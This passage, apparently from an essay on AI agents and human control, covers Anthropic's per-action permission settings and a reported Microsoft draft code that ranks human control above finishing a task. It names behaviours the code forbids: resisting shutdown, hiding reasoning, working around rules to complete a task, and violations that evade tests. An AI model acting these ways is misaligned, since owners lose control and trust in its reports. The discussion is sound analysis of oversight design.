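Besides relying on the model itself, Anthropic lets users set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user can, for example, let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. The company's principles for agents include human values as well as human control, so Claude is closer to the mixture that Herd expects than to his original proposal.

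Microsoft has gone further in specifying which goal should take priority. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for public consultation. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the draft covers the company's in-house MAI models. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft forbids these models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning.

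THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is close to the last row of the table above. Suppose an owner tells a robot to clear the table but never to open the locked outdoor bin. If the indoor bin is full, the robot should leave the remaining papers where they are and tell the owner. It shouldn't look for the key or push the papers into the waste disposal unit.

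The model can follow the rule without understanding its owner especially well, because it only has to recognise when it has run out of permitted ways to finish the task. That is often easier than judging what the owner would have wanted next. The rule doesn't help when the instruction itself is the mistake. If the owner asks it to throw out a pile of papers with a passport in it, throwing out the passport too breaks no rule and finishes the task.

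The draft is also not evidence of how any model behaves, since Microsoft had not yet used it in training when THE Journal reported on it. The 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. For the rule to work, the company will have to score an honest failure above a success that broke the rules, even in tests where the violation is hard to detect. If training rewards only completed tasks, the models will learn to complete them regardless of the code.
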